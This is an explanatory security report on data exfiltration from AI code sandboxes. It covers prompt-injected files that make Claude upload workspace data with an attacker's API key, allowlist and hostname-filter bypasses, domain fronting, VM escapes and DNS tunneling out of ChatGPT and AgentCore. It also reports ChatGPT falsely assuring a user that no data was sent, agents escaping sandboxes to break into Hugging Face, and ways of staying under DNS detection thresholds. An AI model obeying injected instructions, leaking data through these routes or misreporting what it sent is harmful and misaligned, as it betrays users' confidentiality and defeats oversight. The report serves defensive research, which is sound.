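*How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison described on 30 May 2026 as just published, explains the attack more fully. Anthropic doesn't name the people who reported the flaw, but its description closely matches PromptArmor's demonstration. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained instructions and an attacker's key, and Claude uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. Willison identified this as the same Files API route he had covered in January.

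Cowork's proxy now accepts only the session's own token, so it rejects a key that arrives in a document. Rehberger had proposed a similar restriction for claude.ai the previous October. Anthropic doesn't say when it changed the proxy.

Claude.ai may not have the same protection. Its code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, while the proxy Anthropic describes is in Cowork's virtual machine on the user's computer. The post discusses both products but mentions the change only for Cowork.

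There is also some evidence that claude.ai remained exposed after Anthropic began updating Cowork. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), published on 18 March, describes an attack by the security company Oasis Security on claude.ai in its default configuration. The attack began with a search ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address. A flaw in the website's redirects sent anyone who clicked the ad to a new Claude chat with a prompt already filled in and partly hidden from the user.

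When the user pressed Enter, Claude also followed the invisible instructions. It searched the user's past conversations for sensitive information, wrote what it found to a file and uploaded the file with the attacker's API key. The user didn't have to open a document or connect an outside service. The attack was the same as Rehberger's except for how the instructions reached Claude.

Anthropic had fixed the invisible prompts by the time Oasis published. According to Luz, the remaining issues, the upload route and the faulty redirect, were "currently being addressed". That wording remained after the article was updated on 27 May. Luz doesn't date the tests, so they don't show exactly when the route last worked. But the upload would not have been among the unresolved issues in March if Anthropic had closed the route in claude.ai by January.

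Anthropic has not made public whether claude.ai now rejects an attacker's key. Its current list of approved destinations for claude.ai includes api.anthropic.com, but that doesn't answer the question, because Cowork's fix also left that host reachable. Customers who can't accept this uncertainty can switch off network access, which removes the route regardless of which key a document contains.

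## Why does approving a domain not settle who receives the data?

A hostname identifies a service, such as Anthropic's API or Amazon's file storage. On a multi-tenant service, which holds many customers' accounts behind one hostname, the recipient depends on other details in the request, such as the API key, storage bucket or repository. A domain allowlist therefore controls which services the code can contact, but not which of their customers receives the data.

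Anthropic came to this conclusion in May 2026, when it described the Files API leak in Cowork. It had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now considers each entry a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the code, and any attacker who controls it, access to every function behind that domain. Anthropic couldn't solve the problem by removing api.anthropic.com from the list, because Cowork can't work without it.

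Some approved services have functions that can make them contact a third party. The sandbox's allowlist wouldn't apply to that request, because it starts outside the sandbox. When Anthropic changed Cowork's proxy, it also blocked headers that could have made a server fetch something on the program's behalf.

Approving a domain settles who receives the data when one trusted party controls everything behind the hostname. A company that allows only its own data server, for example, knows who will receive an upload. But many of the hosts that code ordinarily needs, such as GitHub or a package registry, are open to anyone who signs up.

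### What a proxy can read in one upload

Suppose code in a sandbox uploads the user's sales spreadsheet to the Files API over HTTPS. The table shows which parts of the request a proxy can read and which part determines who receives the file.

| Field | Content in this upload | Without TLS inspection | With TLS inspection | Identifies the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | An Anthropic server, port 443 | Visible | Visible | No |
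| Hostname | api.anthropic.com | Visible | Visible | No, only the service |
| Method | POST | Hidden | Visible | No |
| Path | The file upload function | Hidden | Visible | No |
| Credential | An API key | Hidden | Visible | Yes |
| Body | The spreadsheet | Hidden | Visible | No |

Without TLS inspection, the proxy cannot distinguish an upload to the user's own account from an upload to an attacker's account on the same domain. It can measure how much data leaves, but a large upload may be legitimate. According to Anthropic, as of May 2026 the proxy built into Claude Code's local sandbox allowed or blocked connections based on the requested hostname without decrypting traffic, and users were responsible for allowing only domains they trusted.

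An IP address is usually even less specific than a hostname. Anthropic points this out for traffic in the opposite direction, when a company lets Claude call its internal systems. The company has to approve a range of addresses shared by all of Anthropic's services, since no customer can get a dedicated range, and this admits traffic from all of Anthropic's infrastructure.

With TLS inspection, the proxy can read the API key in a request, but the key itself doesn't show who owns it. The API can look up the owner but can't determine whose sandbox sent the request. Anthropic therefore put Cowork's token check inside the virtual machine, where the proxy can identify the session's token.

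### Other services put the recipient in other fields

A rule that checks the credential would not work everywhere, because the part of a request that identifies the recipient varies by service. In cloud storage, the bucket name identifies the recipient. It can appear either in the path, after a hostname that all customers share, or at the start of the hostname.

According to Anthropic, the sandbox in Claude Science, its application for researchers, always blocks shared storage addresses that put the bucket's name in the path, and users can't override this. But users can approve an address that begins with the name of a particular bucket. The hostname then determines which bucket receives the data, so even a proxy that can't decrypt traffic can enforce the choice.

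GitHub is harder to filter because it has two interfaces. A REST request about a repository has the repository's name in its path. GraphQL requests all go to the same path, and the body of each request specifies what to read or change. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, an April 2026 article by the developer of a sandbox called Airut, describes a filter that failed because of this difference. The filter restricted REST requests to the project's own repositories but left GraphQL open. Claude, which the developer had set to test the sandbox every night, found the gap after several rounds.

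Anthropic avoids this in the cloud version of Claude Code by refusing all GraphQL requests. According to Anthropic, a dedicated proxy accepts GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and users who supply their own token still can't use GraphQL. As a result, some standard GitHub commands fail, including those for managing pull requests and issues.

Allowing only read methods such as GET doesn't solve the problem either. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of docs.google.com, which companies approve so that agents can read their documents. The same domain serves Google Forms, and a GET request can submit answers to a form if the web address contains them. An attacker who owns the form can receive data this way, and the request needs no stolen password or API key.

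### Common allowlist entries as recipients

Default lists tend to include the same few kinds of service. According to Docker's *Policies*, the "Balanced" default for Docker's agent sandboxes allows AI providers' APIs, package managers, code hosts and container registries. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions has more than 100 entries and also includes cloud storage and monitoring services. The table gives one example of each of four common kinds.

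| Entry | Who can write | Who can read | Misuse from an AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting: github.com | Any account holder, to repositories they control | Everyone, if the repository is public | A developer's test of the Airut sandbox found a route |
| Package registry that accepts publishing: npm | Anyone with a free account | Everyone, if the package is public | Inferred |
| Cloud storage: Amazon S3 | Anyone the bucket's owner permits, which can include the public | Anyone the bucket's owner permits | Demonstrated in AgentCore |
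| Vendor API: api.anthropic.com | Anyone with a valid key | The workspace that owns the key | Demonstrated in claude.ai and Cowork |

In October 2025, Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that it was quite possible that other domains on Claude's "package managers only" list allowed exploits similar to the one using the Files API, but he didn't test any. PromptArmor describes npm and GitHub as risks without demonstrating an attack on either. An injected instruction could lead an agent to publish private data as a package, or to upload it to a public repository or a gist (a text snippet hosted on GitHub).

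These inferences are fairly strong, because GitHub and npm exist to accept files from strangers and show them to other people. It remains uncertain whether a particular sandbox would let the request through and whether the model would comply. For instance, Claude's list of approved domains for chat includes github.com but not GitHub's API host. That removes some functions, but developers also upload code through github.com itself, so leaving out the API host may not be enough to prevent uploads.

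The Files API attack required the attacker's own key, but anyone can read a public repository or package. If the sandbox already has the user's GitHub credentials, an attacker could have the agent publish the data under the user's name and then download it.

A host that accepts uploads can also carry instructions back. PromptArmor warns that an attacker can use content on GitHub to give a compromised agent further orders. In Sonrai's proof of concept against AgentCore, the attacker's program sent commands to the code interpreter through an S3 bucket, which gave the attacker continuing control over the sandbox.

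Approving cloud storage is riskier when the allowlist uses a wildcard. A developer who wants an agent to reach one S3 bucket may approve *.amazonaws.com, which matches every name under that domain. PromptArmor notes that any AWS customer can create a resource there. The rule therefore also admits an attacker's bucket. Azure has the same weakness because a customer can choose the name of a virtual machine under a shared domain.

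The default allowlist for Anthropic's Claude Code cloud sessions includes *.amazonaws.com and storage.googleapis.com, but the company's Claude Science sandbox permanently blocks storage.googleapis.com. Anthropic says a security proxy protects Claude Code's cloud sessions against malicious requests, but doesn't say what the proxy checks. The allowlist alone therefore doesn't prove that an upload to a stranger's storage bucket would succeed.

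Storage hosts can end up on an allowlist because package downloads depend on them. In *proxy.golang.org*, an issue on the Go programming language's tracker, a user pointed out that Go's package mirror sometimes redirects downloads to Google Cloud Storage, and asked for documentation because some companies need the information for their allowlists. If an engineer approves only the mirror, some installations may fail. Adding the shared storage host fixes them, but it also lets the code reach other customers' buckets.

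Monitoring services raise a similar concern. The Claude Code list includes *.datadoghq.com, the domain of Datadog, which collects logs from its customers' software. According to PromptArmor, any service that accepts authenticated writes can be used to send out stolen data if the attacker can supply the credential. An attacker with a Datadog account might therefore be able to receive a file as a log entry, although this is an inference from PromptArmor's rule and not a demonstrated attack.

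### What a package mirror still forwards

Code that connects directly to npm's public registry can use any function the registry offers on that host, including publishing. A read-only package mirror allows only downloads, which is enough for code to install software.

Several settings that Willison found in the container included the name of Artifactory, a widely used package server made by JFrog, so OpenAI probably used it for ChatGPT's mirror. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* describes a "remote repository" as a store that passes on packages from a public registry and keeps copies. Users can download packages through it but can't upload new ones to it.

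When pip installs a Python package through such a server, JFrog's *Metadata Retrieval Cache Period* describes roughly this sequence:

1. Pip asks the server for the index page, which it needs to find the right file.
2. If the server's copy of the page is too old, the server downloads a new one from the public registry.
3. Pip chooses a file and requests it.
4. The server sends its stored copy, or fetches the file from the registry first if it has none.

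The server therefore still sends the names and versions of packages it doesn't have upstream to the public registry. The code in the sandbox chooses those names, and it can request packages that don't exist. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot remote repositories* describes the "not found" error returned when the public registry lacks a package. Artifactory caches a "not found" answer for 30 minutes by default, but this prevents only repeated requests for the same item. A program could therefore pass a small amount of data to the registry in each invented name.

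An attacker would have trouble collecting that data from most registries. The names go to the company or foundation that runs the registry, so the attacker would need access to its logs. This is a much smaller risk than a file upload to an account the attacker controls.

Go is an exception because it has no central registry. Boost Security's *Don't Go with the flaw* explains that the name of a Go package begins with a domain, so any server can host packages. According to the Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database*, if someone requests a package that the public Go mirror doesn't have, the mirror tries to download it from its source. If an attacker owns the domain in the name, the mirror's request goes to the attacker's server.

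The Go mirror also publishes a feed listing the name, version and time of each package version it stores for the first time. It doesn't publish failed requests, which appear only in internal logs. The Go team describes all of this as normal operation. The possible leak is an inference from that description. Each request could carry only a short piece of text, far less than a file upload.

Companies can limit what a mirror forwards. Artifactory has an offline setting that stops requests to the public registry and supplies only stored packages. The Go mirror has an address that serves only stored content, which leaves out some rarely used packages. By contrast, Google Cloud offers a "connector" that stores nothing and sends every request upstream. A mirror may also forward information that the code didn't include in its request. For example, an optional Artifactory setting adds the user's email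 address to requests, according to JFrog's *Smart Remote Repositories*.

A package mirror blocks direct access to the public registry only if that registry is removed from the allowlist. In Claude Science, setting up a Python mirror removes the public Python hosts automatically, but Anthropic notes that npm and GitHub stay on the list. The application also contacts the mirror directly when it builds an environment, so this traffic doesn't appear in the logs of a company's outbound proxy.

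A package mirror is itself a server that code can attack. According to OpenAI, the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 had reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in their test environment's internal package mirror.

### How far the "confused deputy" comparison goes

In computer security, a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story about a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler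 overwrote the records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. His remedy is a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to supply one for the output file, and had none for the billing file. Anthropic uses the word more broadly in the phrase "capability grant", which refers to everything the code can do at an approved host.

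The comparison fits the first half of the Files API attack well. Claude could read the victim's conversations, which the attacker couldn't, and it used the access the user had given it to carry out the attacker's instructions. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's idea to AI agents in general and predicts that they will produce a great many confusable deputies.

Hardy's account of failed repairs also applies to egress filters. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. Every restriction Tymshare added broke some legitimate program, and the rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Filters that inspect paths can become complicated in the same way. The Airut developer had a rule for one GitHub interface and found that GraphQL needed another.

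But the comparison fails for the upload itself. The Tymshare user used the compiler's permission to write where the user was not allowed to, whereas the attacker in the Files API case was allowed to write to their own account and supplied the key for it. An API key works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, since it both identifies an account and gives access to it. Requiring a capability for every upload would not have stopped the theft, because the attacker's document contained a valid one. The sandbox also has to restrict which keys the code may use.

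Exfiltration also causes a different kind of harm from the Tymshare incident. Tymshare lost the integrity of its records because someone changed them without authorization. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, also relate their formal definition of the problem to integrity. Exfiltration is a loss of confidentiality and can leave the original file unchanged.

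A closer match is the confinement problem, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. *User and Process Identity in Access Control* summarizes it as preventing an untrusted program from leaking a customer's confidential input to the program's owner. The attacker in the Files API case doesn't own the assistant, but has written some of the instructions it follows. Solving the confinement problem would mean controlling every channel out of the sandbox, including the package names a mirror forwards and the domain names the code looks up.

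## How do network filters fail to enforce their own allowlists?

When Claude uploaded files to an attacker's Anthropic account, the proxy applied its allowlist correctly, because api.anthropic.com was on it. Filters can also fail by letting code reach a host that the list forbids. A company can shorten a list that permits too much, but a shorter list doesn't help if code can get around the filter.

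Between late 2025 and October 2026, researchers reported enforcement failures in Claude Code, Vercel Sandbox and Claude Cowork for Windows. Anthropic disputes that the Cowork finding is a security problem.

### Two readings of one hostname

Claude Code's sandbox runs on the developer's own computer. The user lists the hosts that sandboxed code may contact, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks each requested hostname against the list. A wildcard such as *.google.com approves every hostname ending in .google.com.

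Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at the device maker Wyze Labs, found that a specially written hostname could get past this comparison, as he explains in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The name starts with the attacker's domain, followed by a special character and an approved ending. The filter matches the ending and allows the connection. When the operating system looks up the address, however, it treats the special character as the end of the name, so the proxy connects to the attacker's domain.

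Guan's warning was for people with a wildcard in their allowlist. An exact entry such as github.com would presumably not have matched the longer name.

An attacker also had to get code running in the sandbox, and could do so through prompt injection. Guan and other researchers had already hijacked AI coding tools on GitHub, including one of Anthropic's, by putting instructions in comments and in the titles of proposed changes. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) lists what the combined attack could take, including source code, cloud and GitHub credentials, and data from internal services.

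The same sandbox had an earlier, simpler flaw. Anthropic's documentation told users that an empty allowlist meant no network access, but the code treated an empty list as no restriction. SecurityWeek credits a different researcher with this discovery, while Lyons reports that Guan found both flaws.

| | Empty-list flaw | Hostname flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed | Users who set an empty list to block all traffic | Users with a wildcard on their list |
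| Start of exposure | 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available | 20 October 2025 |
| Fix | 26 November 2025, in version 0.0.16 of the sandbox library | Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026, according to Anthropic; 2.1.90 in April, according to Guan |
| Public notice | CVE-2025-66479, for the library only | None as of May 2026, apart from the published code change |

### The dispute over the missing notice

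Guan reported the hostname flaw through HackerOne on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. The company told SecurityWeek that it had published the corrected code on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March.

Guan doesn't dispute those dates, but he objects that Anthropic published no security advisory, release note or CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws). The earlier flaw got a CVE, but only for sandbox-runtime, the library Claude Code uses for its sandbox. According to Lyons, Guan asked for another that named Claude Code, and Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library. Guan answers that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library.

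Anthropic's timeline explains why it treated the report as a duplicate, but not why it didn't warn users. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that anyone can view the code change, but few users read a library's source code to check whether their settings worked. Updating protects them from then on, but gives them no reason to replace keys that may already have leaked. Guan advised anyone who had used a wildcard list on a machine with credentials to assume that data may have been stolen at any point in that period. *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports no confirmed exploitation.

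Guan also told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users believe they have a boundary. This seems too strong for the hostname flaw, because the filter still blocked ordinary connections to unlisted hosts and so stopped any attacker who didn't know the bypass. His remark fits the empty-list flaw better, since that filter blocked nothing. In both cases, false confidence also does harm because people supervise a sandboxed agent less. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

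### When an approved server contacts an unapproved one

Vercel, a cloud hosting company, offers developers a sandbox for running code written by AI agents. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes its firewall, which runs on the host machine, outside the microVM, so code in the sandbox can't change it. When the code opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the hostname from the start of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up the encryption. It checks the hostname against a list of domains and the IP address against a separate list of address ranges. If both pass, it normally relays the traffic without decrypting it.

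Vercel documents a known limit of this method. A program gives a hostname in the handshake and again inside the encrypted request, but the two don't have to match. Some servers, including those of content delivery networks (which serve many companies' websites from shared machines), accept a mismatch and use the name inside the request. Code can then name an approved host in the handshake and send its request to a different one, a technique called domain fronting. As in Claude Code, the filter and another program rely on different hostnames, but here the firewall can't detect the difference without decrypting the traffic.

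In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a different route out of Vercel Sandbox, using digital certificates. A certificate is a file that a computer presents to prove its identity when it sets up an encrypted connection, and the computer that receives it may have to contact another server to check it. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how AIR's researchers designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. When the approved server processed the certificate, it triggered a request that carried the stolen information to a server the attacker controlled.

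The sandbox never contacted the attacker. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, told Smalley that "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine" and that the leak is very hard to patch. Tuttle's description suggests one reason is that, for an ordinary approved host, the firewall reads only what it needs from the start of the handshake, so it probably never examines the certificate.

It is debatable whether this counts as a broken filter, because every connection the firewall allowed was to a host on the list. Vercel's own definition suggests it does. In August 2026 the company ran a public contest with up to $1 million in rewards for breaking its sandbox, and the contest covered any method of defeating the firewall to exfiltrate data or reach destinations the customer had not authorized (Vercel, 2026).

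According to Hoffman, Vercel told AIR that it needed time because it was unclear how to patch the flaw. The company did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment and does not appear to have announced a fix since. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, which seemed to have existed for a long time, but couldn't rule it out.

Hoffman presents the finding as a problem for "the standard hardened sandbox of today". AIR demonstrated the attack on Vercel's product, but it could plausibly affect other sandboxes that relay encrypted traffic without reading it, because the approved server makes the final connection. The attack may not work with every host on an allowlist, since it needs an approved server that makes this connection in response to the certificate.

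### Settings that the wrong party can change

A domain list protects the user only if an attacker can't edit it. On 1 July 2026, the security company Armadin published an attack on Claude Cowork for Windows that replaced its domain list. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the attack worked.

A Windows background service passes commands to Cowork's virtual machine, but only from programs with Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin loaded its own code into Anthropic's signed program, so the service accepted its commands. Each command could include its own list of allowed domains, which the service passed on without checking. Armadin supplied a wildcard that matched every host, and its code reached an outside server that the default settings block. Another unchecked option let Armadin run commands as root, the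 account with full control of a Linux system.

Armadin reported this attack to Anthropic on 20 March 2026. Anthropic replied four days later that it did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host computer. Armadin confirmed the attack on version 1.9255.2.0 of Claude Desktop for Windows.

Anthropic's objection has some force because the attack begins in Windows, outside the virtual machine. A malicious document opened in Cowork would not be enough to carry it out, and someone who can already run programs in Windows can usually read the user's files and send them out without Cowork. SiliconANGLE's title calls the attack a "full sandbox escape", but the attacker started on the host. Armadin's code escaped an inner layer of protection and reached the rest of the virtual machine.

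The attacker mainly gains a place to hide. Armadin warns that security software struggles to monitor activity inside a virtual machine on an office worker's computer. Anthropic acknowledges in its own account of Cowork that the isolation that contains Claude also keeps out a company's monitoring software, and that the event logs it offers instead are not the same as live monitoring. An unfiltered connection from inside that machine could therefore help an intruder avoid detection. The unchecked list is worth fixing, but it is a much smaller weakness than a flaw that a document could trigger.

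Attackers could exploit a flaw in Docker's agent sandboxes without first having access to the developer's computer. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw involved "kits", which are agent add-ons that may come from third parties. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains they had authorized but didn't check the destinations again on later runs. A malicious update from the kit's author, or from someone who had taken over the kit, could redirect requests to an attacker's server. Docker would then add the developer's real API key to those requests without asking again, and the security logs didn't show that it had done so.

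The problem affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. Docker introduced it in version 0.43.0 and fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* emphasizes that a single past approval was enough, because the kit's author could later change the destinations the developer had agreed to.

### Did the standard components hold up better?

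In Anthropic's own products, gVisor and the hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) held up, but the custom proxy failed. In May 2026, Anthropic drew the general lesson that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It explains that gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that restricts system calls) have faced well-resourced attackers since long before AI agents existed.

The failure Anthropic had in mind was the Files API upload in Cowork. That is a poor example of faulty code, because the proxy enforced the list it had. Guan's findings support the lesson better. Anthropic fixed both flaws in its own library, and neither depended on a flaw in the operating-system tools that confine Claude Code's processes. Armadin also got in through a service Anthropic had written, and reported no flaw in Hyper-V, the underlying Microsoft hypervisor.

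Later evidence is less favourable to the standard components. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw to gain root access inside Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac. In this attack, called SharedRoot, they then read files across the computer, including login keys and cloud credentials. In May, Anthropic had described the virtual machine as having access only to the user's chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder. According to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Anthropic has partially mitigated the problem, and Cowork now runs its code in the cloud by default.

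Vercel's contest produced a second case. Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had an AI model without safeguards attack the sandbox, and it did not escape. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes how a team at the security company pwn.ai used an AI research system to find a serious flaw within three days. Code in a virtual machine could alter part of a network packet after the host's kernel had checked it. As with the hostname flaw, the system checked one thing and used another. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw exposed the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. The researchers took full control of a host only in laboratory tests.

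Yibelo points out that the error was in Linux's networking code, not in the hypervisor. Anthropic's statement about hypervisors could therefore still be true, but it gives customers little assurance, because a virtual machine's isolation also depends on the host's kernel.

These cases still give some support to Anthropic's view that custom filters are easier to break. An odd hostname was enough to get past Claude Code's filter, and with an empty list no trick was needed, whereas PwnEscape took specialist work on the kernel. But a few published attacks can't establish how often each kind of component fails, since researchers choose what to examine. A flaw in the Linux kernel can also affect many sandbox providers, while a flaw in one vendor's proxy affects that vendor's customers. Vercel had to notify other companies about PwnEscape, but they could all use the same kernel fix. Each company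 that writes its own network filter has to find that filter's mistakes itself or rely on someone like Guan to report them.

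## How does data leave through DNS when connections are blocked?

Code in a sandbox can send data out even when a filter blocks every connection, as long as it can look up domain names. The code puts the data in the name it looks up, and DNS servers outside the sandbox pass that name to whoever owns the domain. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used this technique, called DNS tunneling, to take data from ChatGPT, Amazon's AgentCore and Claude, all of which blocked direct connections to the researchers' servers.

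### How a lookup reaches the attacker

No single server knows the address of every site. Anyone who owns a domain can choose the server that answers questions about the names under it, known as the authoritative name server. Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2017), in *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, give the example of a stolen password, "passw0rd", and an attacker who controls example.com:

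1. Code in the protected network asks its DNS resolver for the address of passw0rd.example.com.
2. The resolver asks one of the internet's root servers, which refers it to the servers for .com.
3. Those servers refer it to the attacker's name server for example.com.
4. The resolver asks the attacker's server about the full name. The attacker now has the password.
5. The attacker's server sends back an answer, and the resolver passes it to the code.

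This is called a recursive lookup because the resolver queries other DNS servers on the code's behalf. The code contacts only the resolver, which the network's owner normally provides and trusts. The password arrives in step 4 even if the site doesn't exist or a firewall would block a connection to it, because the lookup happens before the program tries to connect.

The answer in step 5 should be an address or some other fact about the domain, but the attacker's server chooses its contents and can use it to send a few characters of an instruction. If a program in the sandbox keeps sending lookups and reading the answers, the attacker can give it commands and receive the results, much like someone typing at the machine's command line.

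The attacker needs little more than a cheap domain and a server. Criminals used this method long before AI assistants could run code. In 2014, thieves used malware called FrameworkPOS to steal 56 million credit cards from Home Depot, and Nadler and colleagues tested their detector on a simulation of that malware.

### How much data fits in a domain name

DNS limits a full name to about 253 characters and each label, the part between two dots, to 63. The attacker's domain takes up some of that space. Names also allow only a small set of characters, so each character carries less than a byte of arbitrary data. A program that fills one label can realistically send 45 bytes per lookup, and one that fills the whole name could send perhaps three times as much.

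The table uses the 45-byte figure and assumes ten lookups a second.

| What the attacker wants | Approximate size | Lookups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password | Under 45 bytes | 1 | Immediate |
| A person's name and a one-sentence diagnosis | 135 bytes | 3 | Under a second |
| A page of text | 3,000 bytes | 67 | 7 seconds |
| A 1 MB file | 1,000,000 bytes | About 22,000 | 37 minutes |
| A 30 MB file | 30,000,000 bytes | About 667,000 | 18.5 hours |

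The Files API attack on Claude could send a 30 MB file in one request, so DNS is a poor substitute for stealing a whole archive. But an AI assistant can make up for much of this limit by choosing what to send. Ordinary malware has to send a long contract in full or guess which part matters, while a language model can read the contract and send two sentences about the price.

### Why counting traffic misses small secrets

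Defenders can detect a tunnel by measuring how much text a network sends to each domain. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2023) describes a detector that does this as lookups arrive. It adds up the lengths of the different subdomains requested under each domain, raises an alert if the total passes a threshold, and resets the total every two minutes.

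The researchers tuned the detector on about 51 billion lookups from 753 organizations. A threshold of 15 bytes per second produced around 80 alerts in a week across all of them, which the researchers considered acceptable for many organizations. That threshold allows 1,800 characters over a two-minute window. If each lookup carries 45 bytes of data encoded as about 60 characters, an attacker could make 30 lookups in that window and send 1,350 bytes, nearly half a page of text, without raising an alert. At that rate, a 1 MB file would take about 25 hours to send.

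Ozery and colleagues report that the method can detect rates as low as 0.7 bytes per second. At that rate, a sender can still transmit 84 characters in two minutes, enough for one lookup containing a password. Detection by volume is therefore a reasonable defence against the theft of large files but gives almost no protection for a key.

Changing the length of the window doesn't solve the problem. Nadler and colleagues point out that an hour of traffic may be enough to spot a busy tunnel but not malware that occasionally sends a card number, so their detector collects each domain's lookups over a longer period. But a long window can average away a short burst. When Ozery and colleagues lengthened their window from two minutes to thirty, false alarms fell, but one version of the detector missed one of three real tunnels.

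Harmless software also sends data in domain names. Some antivirus programs look up a name containing the fingerprint of a suspicious file, and the reply from the vendor's name server indicates whether the file is dangerous. At a much higher threshold of 250 bytes per second, the detector flagged only ten domains, six of which belonged to security companies.

Once a detector has identified a malicious domain, the network can refuse all further lookups under it. That limits how much a long theft can take, but it comes too late to protect a password sent in the first lookup. These detectors were designed for offices, where people routinely visit new sites. Code in a sandbox that isn't supposed to reach the internet has much less reason to look up outside names, so a vendor can refuse all of those lookups instead of trying to identify the malicious ones.

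### ChatGPT: a pasted prompt and a false doctor

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) describes a DNS route out of the container where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct connections from the container, but the code could still look up outside domain names.

The DNS route may well have been open when Willison tested the container in January 2026, since OpenAI didn't finish closing it until 20 February. Someone who tests a sandbox by trying to load a web page will see an error whether or not the DNS route is open. To find the leak, the tester has to control a domain and watch for lookups at its name server.

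Check Point's attack began when the user pasted the attacker's prompt into a chat. After that, each new message could leak. The prompt determined what was sent, such as the user's words, text from an uploaded file, or a summary ChatGPT had written. In a video demonstration, summaries of the user's messages went to an outside server without any warning or request for approval.

People paste prompts from strangers, and websites and forums are full of supposedly superior prompts for work. Check Point Research suggests that an attacker could advertise a malicious prompt as a way to unlock paid features for free. A user expecting such a hack might not be surprised by a long block of unreadable text. The lure is plausible, but Check Point didn't measure how many people would fall for it.

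In the second scenario, the user didn't have to paste anything. ChatGPT users can build a "GPT", a customized version of the assistant with its own instructions and files, and share it with other people. The builder normally can't see those people's conversations. Check Point built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor and hid the attack in it. A user uploaded a PDF of lab results with the patient's name on it, described some symptoms and asked what the results meant. The GPT gave a medical assessment, and the attacker's server received it along with the patient's identity.

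The user then asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT replied confidently that it had not and that the file was stored only in a secure internal location.

According to Check Point, the model assumed its environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognize the lookups as a transfer that it should resist or ask the user about. That seems likely, although Check Point doesn't report testing the model when it knew DNS was open. When a GPT sends data to another company through an "Action", OpenAI's official route for this, the user sees the destination and the data and can refuse. DNS lookups from the container didn't go through this approval step.

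Check Point also used the answers to its DNS lookups to send commands into the container. This gave it a remote shell, which is a command line controlled from another machine. The results went back to the attacker's server without appearing in the chat. The model's safety checks didn't apply because the model no longer chose the commands. The shell gave Check Point control inside the container, but the company doesn't report breaking out into OpenAI's other systems.

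OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem itself. OpenAI had the fix fully in place on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before publication. Neither company has said when the route opened or when OpenAI found it, so the length of exposure is unknown. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously, but didn't say whether anyone had searched past DNS traffic for signs of an attack.

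### AgentCore: the same leak, found twice

Two security teams independently found that code in AgentCore's sandbox mode could send data out through DNS. AWS had advertised this mode as completely isolated.

BeyondTrust (2026) found the leak first. Its researchers asked the code interpreter to contact a server they were monitoring. The command appeared to fail, but the DNS lookup had reached the server. They reported this to AWS, whose security team asked for a full demonstration of two-way communication. Seven weeks later, the researchers showed AWS a working remote shell.

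Unit 42's researchers noticed that AWS had given the sandbox an address for uploading logs to S3. To use that address, the sandbox had to be able to look up at least one name. They tried google.com, which is unrelated to AWS, and it resolved. They then looked up a name beginning with "my-secret" under their own domain, and their name server recorded the query at once. The query came from an Amazon IP address, as expected if AWS's resolver had forwarded it.

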